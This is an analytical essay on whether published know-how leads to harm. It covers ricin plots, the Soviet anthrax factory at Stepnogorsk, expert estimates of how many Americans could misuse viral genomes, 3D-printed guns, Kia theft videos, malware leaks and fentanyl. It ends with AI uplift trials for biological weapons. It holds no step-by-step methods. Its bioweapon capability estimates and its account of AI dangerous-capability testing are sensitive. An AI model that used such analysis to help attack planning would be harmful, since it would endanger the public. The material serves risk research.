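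Ricin is the clearest example of a biological poison made from published instructions. In the early 1990s four members of the Patriots Council, an anti-tax group in Minnesota, learned how to make it from a mail-order pamphlet. They were still discussing whether to target tax agents, federal marshals or local sheriffs when the FBI arrested them. In 1993 Thomas Lavy tried to drive into Canada with ricin, four guns and $89,000 in cash, and investigators later found mail-order books on poisons in his cabin. The Department of Justice calculated that he had enough ricin to kill more than 32,000 people if each received a separate dose. He killed himself before trial, and the ricin harmed nobody.

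These cases are evidence that written instructions can be useful. But ricin does not spread from person to person, so a poisoner still has to get it to the victims, and the pamphlets were little help with that.

Terrorist attacks with biological agents have been rare and have killed few people. The Global Terrorism Database lists 33 between 1970 and 2019, out of roughly 200,000 terrorist attacks. They killed nine people and injured 806, most of them in Oregon. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. These events are too few to show whether the internet made any difference, and one successful release of a contagious virus would do more harm than every attack in the database combined.

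### Five years at Stepnogorsk

In most failed plots, the attacker lacked several things, so it is hard to say which one caused the failure. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is more informative because its scientists had nearly everything they needed. The biodefence specialist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

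A Russian institute developed an anthrax weapon and sent it to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The factory received extensive written protocols and samples of the germ. It also had state funding and professional staff, and did not have to hide from the police. It still took five years to achieve production. The staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until a team from the original institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to local equipment, conditions and skills, and the resulting weapon differed from the Russian one. The producers of a Soviet smallpox weapon had the same trouble and also needed its designers on site.

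Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it is a mistake to treat tacit knowledge as a list of laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know that what they do is important. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. No single person has all of it, and a secret programme has trouble building it up because secrecy hinders learning. In the 1960s, James Frank had made a similar point about atomic bombs, that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but understanding is much harder to transfer.

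Stepnogorsk comes close to a controlled test of written instructions, since intent, money, materials and protocols were all in place and the factory still could not produce the weapon. The barrier for terrorists is probably lower, because the Soviet military wanted a reliable product on an industrial scale, while a terrorist might be satisfied with a small, crude batch that worked once. Wellerstein raises the same issue about nuclear weapons, where a blast too weak to interest a military could still kill a great many people. The five years are therefore good evidence that protocols leave out some of the necessary knowledge, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how long a less ambitious attacker would need.

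### Lack of ability and lack of desire

Attacks with these weapons may be rare because few people can carry them out, or because few want to. The specialists Olvera interviewed in 2026 for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gave both reasons. Biological weapons are hard to make and poorly suited to most purposes. An attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating one's own side first would reveal the plan. Bombs, guns, chemicals and cyberattacks are cheaper, faster and more predictable.

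If inability alone explained why these attacks are rare, the files should contain many failed attempts, as they do for bombs. They contain few, which suggests that most violent people never try to make these weapons. The shift to knives and vehicles in Europe also suggests this. But inability and lack of interest are hard to separate, because people tend not to want weapons they expect to fail at making. If such a weapon became easy to make, it might attract attackers who had never considered it.

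The argument about bad weapons also applies only to attackers with limited aims. A group that wants territory or concessions has good reason to avoid an uncontrollable epidemic. A doomsday cult like Aum, which put a great deal of money and effort into biological weapons, may not. So the preferences of ordinary terrorists are a weak guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe, which depends on the few people who would welcome such an epidemic.

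How many people have the ability? Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Each began with a large population and removed those who lacked something:

| | Matt Sharkey, RAND | Michael Montague, Archimedes Network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | About 100,000 academic life scientists and doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry scientists and technicians |
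| Knowledge and skill | 75% have the basic skills; about a third of those still left could work out the method from publications | 10% know how to turn an assembled genome into a live virus |
| Equipment | 20–30% have access | One laboratory in ten has it |
| Long, unsupervised access | No reduction | One person in 100 |
| Result | 6,000 to 10,000 | 40 to 70 |

Sharkey thought that adding the private sector could raise his figure by a factor of 1.5 to 3. His total follows from the shares he gives if 20–30% of all 100,000 people have the equipment. If he meant 20–30% of those with the basic skills, the total should be slightly lower, at 5,000 to 7,500. This difference hardly matters when the gap is about a hundredfold or more.

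Olvera says the two men disagreed mainly about how hard it is to produce a live virus from a genome, and about whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night. In their calculations, the second disagreement accounts for nearly all of the gap between their estimates. Without the requirement for long, unsupervised access, Montague's figure would be 4,000 to 7,000, which overlaps with Sharkey's. Montague starts with a larger population but takes a stricter view of who has the knowledge, and these differences roughly cancel out. The two experts are therefore closer on how many people have the skill and equipment than on how many could use them in secret for several hundred days.

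Both estimates multiply many guesses together, so errors can compound. Montague treats knowledge and equipment as independent, but the people who know how to produce a live virus probably learned it in laboratories equipped for the work. If all of them did, his reduction for equipment counts the same restriction twice, and his answer should be 400 to 700. Righetti is more pessimistic than either, with a figure of one in five for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. Sharkey's figures imply 6% to 10% of academic biologists, and Montague's about one in 10,000 of his broader group.

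The expected number of attackers is the number of people capable of an attack multiplied by the share of them who would carry one out. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable person in 10,000 would do so at some point. Among 70 capable people, the chance of at least one attacker would be less than 1%. Among 10,000 there would be one on average, and if some new source of help made a million people capable, there would be a hundred, provided the newcomers were just as likely to want an attack. The rarity of that desire is therefore reassuring only while the capable group stays small. Olvera's interviewees expected that laboratory robots could eventually reduce the skill required, although whether AI can supply tacit knowledge is disputed. Olvera also thinks that desire could grow, for example if economic upheaval left more people angry and with little to lose.

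## Gun designs that anyone can download and print

Laboratory robots that replace a biologist's skill are still largely a forecast, but a modest equivalent for guns arrived in 2013. Someone with a bomb recipe still has to make the bomb, whereas a printable gun file gives instructions to a 3D printer, which builds objects in layers, usually of plastic. The printer does some of the work that used to take a skilled machinist, so the file can increase the share of people who succeed in making a working weapon, as well as the share who find instructions. The release date of the first complete design is known, so we can measure how long criminal use took to follow.

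### The first pistol and the order to remove it

In early May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by law student Cody Wilson, posted the files for a single-shot plastic pistol. The company counted more than 100,000 downloads in two days, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. The State Department then told Wilson to take the files down, because posting them where foreigners could read them might amount to exporting arms without a licence. Motherboard's *After 100,000 Downloads, State Department Orders 3D Printed Gun Files Taken Down* reported that he complied, but said removing the data from public access altogether "might be an impossible standard".

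The download count is poor evidence of danger. Nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded the design had a 3D printer, and the pistol was worse than almost any gun sold in an American shop.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *3D-Printed Guns* (2018), a Texas judge treated the files as speech but left the restriction in place because the government had a substantial interest in controlling military information. In April 2018 the State Department changed its position and agreed to let the company post the files. A group of states sued, and that August a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change.

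The Seattle order did little to limit access. It applied only to posting the files on the open internet, so Defense Distributed mailed them to American customers on USB drives. Other websites republished the files anyway, according to the Austin American-Statesman's *3D printer gun plans proliferate despite court action*. In 2020 the company resumed distributing the files through its website, with screening meant to exclude people abroad and unlicensed people in New Jersey.

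In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company's challenge to that law failed in a federal appeals court in February 2026. Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive use, and that the company had not given enough detail to show that its files were anything more. The court refused to rehear the case in April, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond to the company's petition, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026).

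If the ruling stands, states may be able to restrict a file that runs a machine even where they could not suppress a manual with the same content. But copies circulated throughout the litigation, so researchers still have no period without the files for comparison.

### How the designs changed

Most later designs combined printed parts with ordinary metal components. These guns lasted longer, but they mainly helped people in the United States, because many other countries also restrict the metal components. In 2020 an online group released a semi-automatic design that needed no regulated gun parts, which made printing more useful in countries with strict gun laws. Users still needed ammunition, which those countries also control.

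Printers also got better and cheaper. Wilson's group made its pistol on a second-hand industrial machine that cost about $8,000. Ten years later, hobbyists could buy a capable printer for a few hundred dollars.

Federal law generally lets Americans make guns for their own use, so hobbyists could openly test one another's designs, report failures and publish corrections. In doing so, they wrote down some of the know-how that people usually gain only through practice. Bomb-makers have no comparable legal hobby, which may partly explain why Kenney's adviser found so many useless recipes still circulating.

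### Recoveries in the United States

ATF uses the term "privately made firearms" for homemade guns, which newspapers call ghost guns. Most have no serial number. The figures below, from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, count the ones police recovered and submitted for tracing. The total includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, because federal law treats each one as a machine gun. The right-hand column excludes them, and a dash means ATF gives no figure for the devices that year.

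| Year | Privately made firearms traced | Without conversion devices |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | – |
| 2018 | 2,648 | – |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 21,674 |

The total rose seventeenfold in six years, partly because police learned to recognise and report these guns. It levelled off in 2023, and excluding conversion devices it fell by about 11% (ATF's tables give different counts of the devices, so the figure is approximate). ATF associates the guns with about 1,692 homicides and attempted homicides and 4,106 other violent offences, which together equal about 6% of all traces. Most of the other traces came from weapons offences such as illegal possession, or from cases where police gave no specific crime.

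Nobody has published a national figure for the share that were printed. The early recoveries were typically pistols assembled from commercial kits, and ATF improved its system for recording printed guns only in August 2024. City counts are the best substitute. Everytown (2025), a gun-control group, found 20 cities with five years of data on printed guns. Police in those cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025).

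Recoveries of printed guns in New York City rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024. Police had seized 304 ghost guns of all kinds by 10 August 2024, according to Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*. If both counts use the same definitions, printed guns made up at most about 40% of the ghost guns seized in 2024. The true share was probably well below that, because the 304 excludes the last four and a half months of the year. By the same date in 2026, police had seized 199 ghost guns, about 6% of all guns seized, but they said that printed guns were still increasing.

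Kits have meanwhile become harder to buy. A federal rule began treating some of them as firearms in August 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025. Polymer80, once the largest kit maker, closed in 2024 after a wave of lawsuits and new state laws, according to Smoking Gun's *Glock named top maker of crime guns recovered in US cities*. Everytown found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. Some people who now print guns may be former kit buyers, so some printed guns may be replacing other homemade ones.

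The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) compared the rise in printed guns to the early spread of kits. The growth rates are similar. Printed guns increased tenfold in the 20 cities from 2020 to 2024, while traces of all privately made firearms increased twelvefold from 2017 to 2021. But the count of printed guns started at only 32, and some of their increase probably also comes from better identification.

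### Two attacks, a civil war and many seizures

On 9 October 2019 Stephan Balliet, a far-right extremist, tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where about 50 people were observing Yom Kippur. He had built his own guns, some with printed parts, and one of his stated aims was to prove that improvised weapons worked. The synagogue door held, but he killed two people nearby. His guns repeatedly jammed, which probably saved lives. Much of his arsenal was metal, so the attack is only partly a test of printed guns.

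Five years later, on 4 December 2024, a gunman shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a Manhattan street. Everytown (2025) cited the killing in its call for controls on printed guns and described the weapon as a homemade firearm. Police said that the pistol they found on the suspect, Luigi Mangione, was partly printed and had metal components. He pleaded not guilty. Mangione had no known conviction that would have barred him from buying a pistol, so he could probably have bought one legally. If he was the gunman, using a printed gun would have avoided a record of the sale, but police still arrested him within five days, after someone recognised him in a restaurant.

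Insurgents in Myanmar had a much greater need for printed guns, because some had almost no weapons after the army seized power in February 2021. These groups printed semi-automatic guns from a design released the year before. They reportedly used the guns in early ambushes and then largely abandoned them as they captured, bought or built better weapons.

The European record consists mostly of arrests and seizures. In 2019 a London student became the first person convicted in Britain of making a gun with a 3D printer, and in 2020 Spanish police raided a workshop in Tenerife. A British criminal was later jailed for 13 years and eight months, according to the National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed*. The Connaught Telegraph's *Gardaí seize 3d-printed firearm, cannabis and prescription tablets in Mayo search* (2026) reported that Irish police found a printed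 gun during a drugs search on 30 September 2026. Europe has no count comparable to ATF's, so these cases show that some criminals print guns, but not how many do.

Seizure figures can also make the problem look larger than it is. News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026) reports that police in New Zealand seized 67 illegal guns and 1,489 printed parts in one week of October 2026. One workshop that officers searched that week held 358 printed parts but only five working printed guns and 33 rounds of ammunition, according to a police statement in LiveNews.co.nz's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026).

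### What a printed gun replaces

David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control organisation, told NPR in the report WUFT carried that printed guns have spread fastest in the American places with the strictest gun laws. We would expect this pattern if people print guns as a substitute for buying them, because few people will bother to print a gun if they can easily buy a better one.

The 1/*q* rule, applied here to invented figures, gives a rough limit on how much printing could increase the number of armed attackers. If 95% of people who want to shoot someone can already get a gun, the increase is at most about 5%. In a country where only 20% can get one, printing could multiply the number by up to five.

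The United States is probably close to the first case. Owners and dealers reported more than a million guns stolen between 2017 and 2021, according to ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*. Everytown notes that gun homicides and total recoveries of crime guns were falling while recoveries of printed guns rose. So a murder with a printed gun in the United States shows added harm only if the killer was unable to get another gun or unwilling to use one that police could trace.

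Some Americans probably do meet that test. People under 25 made up 39% of the known possessors of privately made firearms in 2022 and 2023, up from 33% in the previous five years, and licensed dealers cannot sell handguns to anyone under 21. A convicted felon in Wisconsin, whom ATF investigated in 2021, was also barred from buying guns. But he was making guns in his basement and trading them for methamphetamine, so he may well have known someone who could have supplied a stolen one.

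Where guns are hard to buy, an attacker without a printed gun would more often use a knife or a car, or not attack at all. If printed guns were adding deaths in Britain or Germany, shootings with them should rise without a matching fall in stabbings or in shootings with other guns.

Organised criminals in those countries have other sources of guns. Interpol's *Over 2,800 illegal firearms and 40,000 pieces of ammunition seized* (2026) describes a two-week operation in Europe and Asia that revealed heavy trafficking in weapons from conflict zones. Printing probably offers more to a loner with no criminal contacts, such as Balliet. Even in his case, it is uncertain whether printing added to the harm, because he might have killed more people with a car.

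Myanmar's resistance fighters had few other weapons at first, so printing guns probably did add to what they could do, though the effect faded once they had better weapons. Whether this counts as harm depends partly on one's view of the war.

### How long regular use took

Balliet attacked six years after the first file appeared, and fighters in Myanmar began printing guns about two years after that attack. For ordinary crime, the delay depends on what counts as regular use. In 2020, seven years after the release, police in Everytown's 20 cities found an average of fewer than two printed guns per city. By 2024, after eleven years, the average was about 16, still a small fraction of all the guns they recovered.

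In 2018 an observer could still easily have concluded that the danger was imaginary. That August, the National Rifle Association and the National Shooting Sports Foundation maintained that criminals were unlikely to accept the cost and effort of printing guns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2018). Their view described the previous five years reasonably well but was a poor forecast. The original files were available throughout, but printers became cheaper, hobbyists improved the designs, and from 2022 tighter rules on kits gave some people a new reason to print.

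Published designs that have long gone unused may therefore come into use if many people can work cheaply and legally on the remaining obstacles. The main obstacle to a terrorist atomic bomb is obtaining fissile material, which the public cannot work on in this way.

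## Where published know-how was followed by widespread harm

Printed guns took about a decade to turn up regularly in American crime, and bombings fell while bomb recipes spread. Neither record supports a general rule that published know-how is harmless. In the same thirty years the public got working attack software, easier ways of making drugs and a trick for stealing cars. Much more harm followed these, in some cases within weeks.

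### Stolen Kias and Hyundais

An electronic immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless it detects the right key. In the United States, immobilisers were standard on only 17% of Hyundai and Kia's 2011 models, compared with 92% of other brands', according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's news release *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. Thieves in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, learned a quick way to steal the cars without immobilisers, and from 2021 people spread the method through videos on social media.

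The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurance claims, estimated that theft claims for the two brands in Wisconsin were over 30 times as high in 2021 as in 2019. In Colorado they were over 10 times as high, and increases were much smaller in most other states. The cars had been just as easy to steal in 2019, in every state. The main change in Wisconsin was that more people knew the trick.

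Car theft overall rose during the pandemic, when many teenagers were out of school, but by far less than thirtyfold. A better test of the method's role is the software that the companies began offering in 2023 to block it. Claims for theft of the whole car were 64% lower for cars with the upgrade than for those without it. An update by HLDI (2025) put the difference at 46% for all theft claims, including those for stolen parts and belongings. Owners who got the upgrade may also have parked more carefully, but that would not explain why vandalism claims rose for upgraded cars. Thieves may have broken into those cars and then failed to drive them away.

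By the 1/*q* rule, a thirtyfold rise means that at most one in thirty would-be thieves could already steal these cars. That assumes the videos only taught people who already wanted to steal one. They probably also made more people want to, since a film of a joyride can make theft look fun as well as show how it's done, and nobody has separated the two effects. Some thieves may also have switched from other brands, in which case total car theft rose by less than these claims suggest.

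Most of the harm was to property, but in February 2023 the federal road safety agency said that the thefts had led to at least 14 reported crashes and eight deaths.

### Software flaws before and after disclosure

Some programming mistakes let outsiders into a computer. Security researchers publish these flaws so that people can fix them, but attackers read the same notices. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) summarises a study of the consequences, first presented in 2012. The two researchers, who had both worked at the antivirus company Symantec, searched its records of files downloaded to 11 million Windows computers between 2008 and 2011. They looked for malicious files that used a flaw before anyone had announced it, and found 18 such flaws.

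Before disclosure, the attacks lasted 312 days on average, and attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Of the other flaws disclosed in those years that attackers later used, 42% were in use within 30 days of disclosure.

The 100,000 figure is the top of the range, and it measures activity better than damage, because antivirus software usually blocks the files it detects. Attackers often repackage one malicious file many times to get past antivirus programs, which inflates the count, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging alone could explain so large a rise. They also found the files through antivirus signatures, most of which were probably written after disclosure, so early versions that had already disappeared may be missing from the count.

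Attackers also had working attacks for all 18 flaws beforehand, so the difficult work of developing them was already done. The jump therefore shows how fast a proven method spreads, not what happens when researchers announce a flaw that no attacker has found.

A jump in attacks after disclosure also doesn't settle whether disclosure does more harm than good. Without disclosure, the quiet attacks would have continued against people who had no way to protect themselves. Supporters of full disclosure even count on the extra attacks to push software companies to fix their products. Bilge and Dumitras thought that settling the argument would require data they did not have on how quickly people install the fixes.

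### Mirai and the 2017 leak

Mirai was a program that took over badly secured cameras, video recorders and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic until they went offline. It appeared in August 2016, and on 30 September its author posted the code on a hacking forum, reportedly hoping copies would help hide his own network. The post gave readers a finished program, whereas a notice about a flaw leaves them to write the attack themselves.

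*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, traces what followed. The researchers found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that many people were running their own versions of Mirai. On 21 October, one of the newer networks attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and many well-known sites were unreachable for hours. In November another operator added a new way of infecting routers, and about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers lost service. The researchers counted 15,194 attacks by the end of February 2017.

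It is less clear whether the release made the total problem bigger. The researchers began counting attacks only three days before the author posted the code, so there is no baseline. Several variants existed by then, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, and the record-breaking attack on journalist Brian Krebs's website had already happened.

Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* reported in October 2016 that copycats had more than doubled the network. But Antonakakis and colleagues, who counted active devices hourly, found 200,000 to 300,000 infections both before the leak and for weeks after it. The number reached 600,000 only briefly, at the end of November, and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February, probably because some network operators had acted.

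Competition may explain why the total did not grow faster. Each copy of Mirai removed rival infections from any device it captured, so the new operators were partly competing for the same cameras. Once the code was freely available, would-be operators were no longer limited by skill but by the supply of vulnerable devices.

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix for the most important flaw the tools exploited a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May the WannaCry attack used one of the tools to lock files on hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. In June an attack called NotPetya, which used the same tool, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and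 destroyed their data. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

The timing strongly suggests that the leak mattered. It probably brought the attacks forward and made them larger, but we can only guess how much damage there would have been without it. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, and both accused states had capable hackers who might have built something similar. NotPetya also had ways of spreading that did not depend on the leak.

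In both episodes, people copied working software. Unlike a bomb manual, a program carries out much of what its author knew how to do, and every user benefits equally from that.

### How few flaws attackers use

These are the worst cases from a very large catalogue. Organisations published 4,275 software flaws in January 2026 and 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code.

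Attackers use very few published security flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of flaws VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers began using about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in earlier periods, although far more were available. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%.

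Estimates of the share of published flaws that attackers have exploited vary by source. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study that found evidence of exploitation for 5% of flaws. The US government's official list covered only 0.5%, partly because it is limited to flaws that matter to federal systems and critical infrastructure. All such lists miss attacks that nobody noticed. The scoreboard Zero Day Clock doesn't calculate a share, because more organisations can now register flaws, which increases the number published but not the number listed as exploited.

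Harm can also grow while the share of published flaws that are exploited falls. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose by 105% in a year and additions to the official list by 37%. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than its figure for 2025. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4% in November. If that is right, the number of exploited flaws has grown about as fast as the number published, and faster than the official list. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after publication, so the 2026 figures will rise.

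Most published flaws therefore do no known harm, but a few do a great deal. WannaCry needed only one flaw, and the average harm across all published flaws would have been a poor guide to the damage that one could do.

### Designer drugs and fentanyl

Makers of recreational drugs also read the scientific literature. David Nichols, a chemist at Purdue University, described how they had used his work in *Legal highs*, a column published in Nature in January 2011. He studied how ecstasy and similar drugs act on the brain. Between 1992 and 1997 his laboratory published three papers on a related compound, which rats responded to as if it were ecstasy. Other people began making it into tablets. By 2002 six deaths had been associated with its use, though some of the people who died had also taken other drugs, or very large doses.

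Nichols thought that a knowledgeable, careful reader of the papers might have seen the danger. The makers seem to have looked no further than the comparison with ecstasy. In an interview with Sanders for Science News, Nichols recalled a maker of "legal highs", drugs too new to have been banned, who had told a newspaper that he searched the literature and found Nichols's work particularly valuable.

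More than 560 such drugs have appeared since the mid-2000s, by Extance's count in Chemistry World. Drug laws were a large part of the reason. *Legal highs* (Baumeister, Tojo and Tracy, 2015) describes how makers replace each banned substance with a slightly altered one. Nichols and Fantegrossi think synthetic substitutes for cannabis would probably never have appeared if cannabis had been legal and easy to get.

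So the bans gave the makers a motive, and they found ideas in the journals. If Nichols had withheld his three papers, the makers might have picked another compound from someone else's papers, and it could have been safer or more dangerous. Withholding the whole literature would have left them guessing, but it would also have prevented the medicines the research was meant to produce. Nichols did once decide not to study a molecule he knew was very toxic.

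Fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin, killed far more people. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to more than 30,000 in 2018. They exceeded 70,000 a year from 2021 to 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, before falling sharply in 2024.

*The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids* (Pardo, Taylor and colleagues, 2019), a RAND study, describes several American outbreaks of illegal fentanyl since the late 1970s. They were mostly local, and only one lasted more than two years. Each depended on one or a few capable chemists, so the supply stopped when the police found the laboratory. Easier methods of synthesis, which people shared online, helped to remove this limit on production.

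But Pardo and colleagues list several other changes from about the same time. China's chemical industry had grown beyond what regulators could oversee. Buyers could order online and pay anonymously, and fentanyl is so strong that a valuable quantity fits in an ordinary parcel. Suppliers switched to it because it was cheap, and most users had not asked for it.

The location of the deaths suggests that published information was not enough by itself to cause an epidemic. Anyone could read the new methods, yet by 2017 the deaths were concentrated in the eastern United States and parts of Canada, and most of Europe had escaped. Estonia's fentanyl market was already about twenty years old in 2019, and a heroin shortage appears to have been one of its causes. The simpler methods probably made the American epidemic larger and harder to stop, but this record does not show what fraction of the deaths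 they caused. Some of the deaths would have happened without fentanyl, because it was partly replacing heroin, which also kills.

### Publicity and suicide

Publicity about suicide can also lead to deaths. A 2020 meta-analysis in the BMJ by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and that when reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30%. Some of the people who used that method may otherwise have used another. But when governments have made a common method harder to obtain, suicides by that method have usually fallen, and only some people have switched to another. Many suicidal crises pass quickly, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

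### What the cases have in common

Leaving suicide aside, five conditions recur in the cases where harm spread. Bombs and biological weapons meet few of them.

| Condition | Car theft | Computer attacks | Illegal drugs | Bombs | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials at hand | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Little skill needed | Yes | Yes, with a ready-made tool | For sellers, not makers | No | No |
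| Quick feedback from failed tries | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, but failure can kill | No |
| Many people with a motive | Yes | Yes, often profit | Yes, profit | Few | Very few |
| Low risk of punishment | Yes | Yes, especially across borders | Until a ban | No | No |

Quick feedback probably matters more than it seems to. A thief who fails to start one car can try the next within minutes, and an attacker's program can try thousands of devices in an hour, so even someone with a small chance of success per attempt will succeed before long. By contrast, someone testing a bomb risks injury or arrest each time, and the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk needed years of experiments.

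The table also shows two ways around a lack of skill. One expert can write a program for thousands of people to run, and one chemist can supply thousands of dealers. Bombs have no comparable mass market, partly because few people want to buy them.

The motive is also different. The earlier arithmetic started with people who want to attack, but a fentanyl dealer wants money and would usually prefer the customer to live. Far more people will accept harm to strangers as a by-product of making money than want to hurt them. As for punishment, American police solve only about one car theft in ten. The three young men who created Mirai pleaded guilty and, after helping the FBI with other cases, received probation.

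The teenagers who blew up mailboxes in the 1990s met these conditions quite well, except that failure could hurt them. They had the materials, needed little skill, were numerous and seldom faced serious punishment. Yet bombings fell as recipes spread online, which is not what this list would lead us to expect.

The 1/*q* rule suggests another condition, that the know-how was scarce before it was published. Few people knew how to steal a Kia in 2019, and almost nobody outside the National Security Agency had its hacking tools until the leak, whereas bomb recipes were easy to find long before the web. The new method must also work better than the ones people already use. Lock-picking lessons are free online, practice is safe and there are many burglars, yet burglary in the United States has kept falling, probably in part because forcing a door is quicker.

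Even with those additions, the list deserves limited trust, because it is based on cases already known to have ended badly. With seven conditions and only a handful of cases, one can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Several conditions are also matters of degree. Printed guns took less and less skill to make and gave hobbyists quick feedback for years before criminals used many of them, and the list gives no way to predict that delay.

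Attackers leave the great majority of published software flaws alone, even though their motives and their low risk of arrest are much the same whichever flaw they choose. These conditions may make widespread harm possible, but they don't make it likely for any particular piece of know-how.

A proper test of the list would apply it to know-how whose effects are still unknown. For example, the list predicts that AI-assisted computer intrusions will become common long before AI-assisted biological attacks do, although most rival explanations predict the same.

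## Trials that compare AI help with internet search

AI companies and research groups have tried to measure what AI adds to the danger without waiting for attacks. They give some people an AI model and the internet, give others only the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Most of these "uplift trials" concern biological weapons.

The internet-only control group shows what people can already do with search engines, videos and published papers, a comparison that records of bombings and arrests lack. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, any difference in results should come only from AI or chance, so the difference estimates how much AI helps beyond the internet.

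An AI model's exam results can't show whether it helps a beginner more than internet search does. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems, while virologists working within their own specialities answered 22.1% correctly. But a beginner may not know what to ask the model, or may find the same answer with a search engine.

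### What the researchers measure

Some trials use test questions, which are quick to mark. Others ask people to write a plan for an attack. A plan covers more of the steps than test questions do, but experts have to guess whether it would work, because nobody carries it out. A few trials put people in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous organism. These trials show whether people can do the work, but they take weeks and cost a lot.

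The early trials used written plans and found little benefit from AI. In RAND's study (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without AI models from the summer of 2023. Experts rated the plans made with and without AI about equally workable (p = 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biology experts and 50 students in 2024. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. With samples this small, both studies could have missed a moderate effect, and companies have long since replaced the models tested.

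### What AI companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Specialists in biological and chemical defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for help equal to a world-leading expert's.

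Anthropic also paired five biologists with AI specialists and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and one of the non-specialist teams beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

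However, Anthropic describes no internet-only group for either exercise, so neither measures marginal uplift, the help a model gives beyond internet search. The company says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

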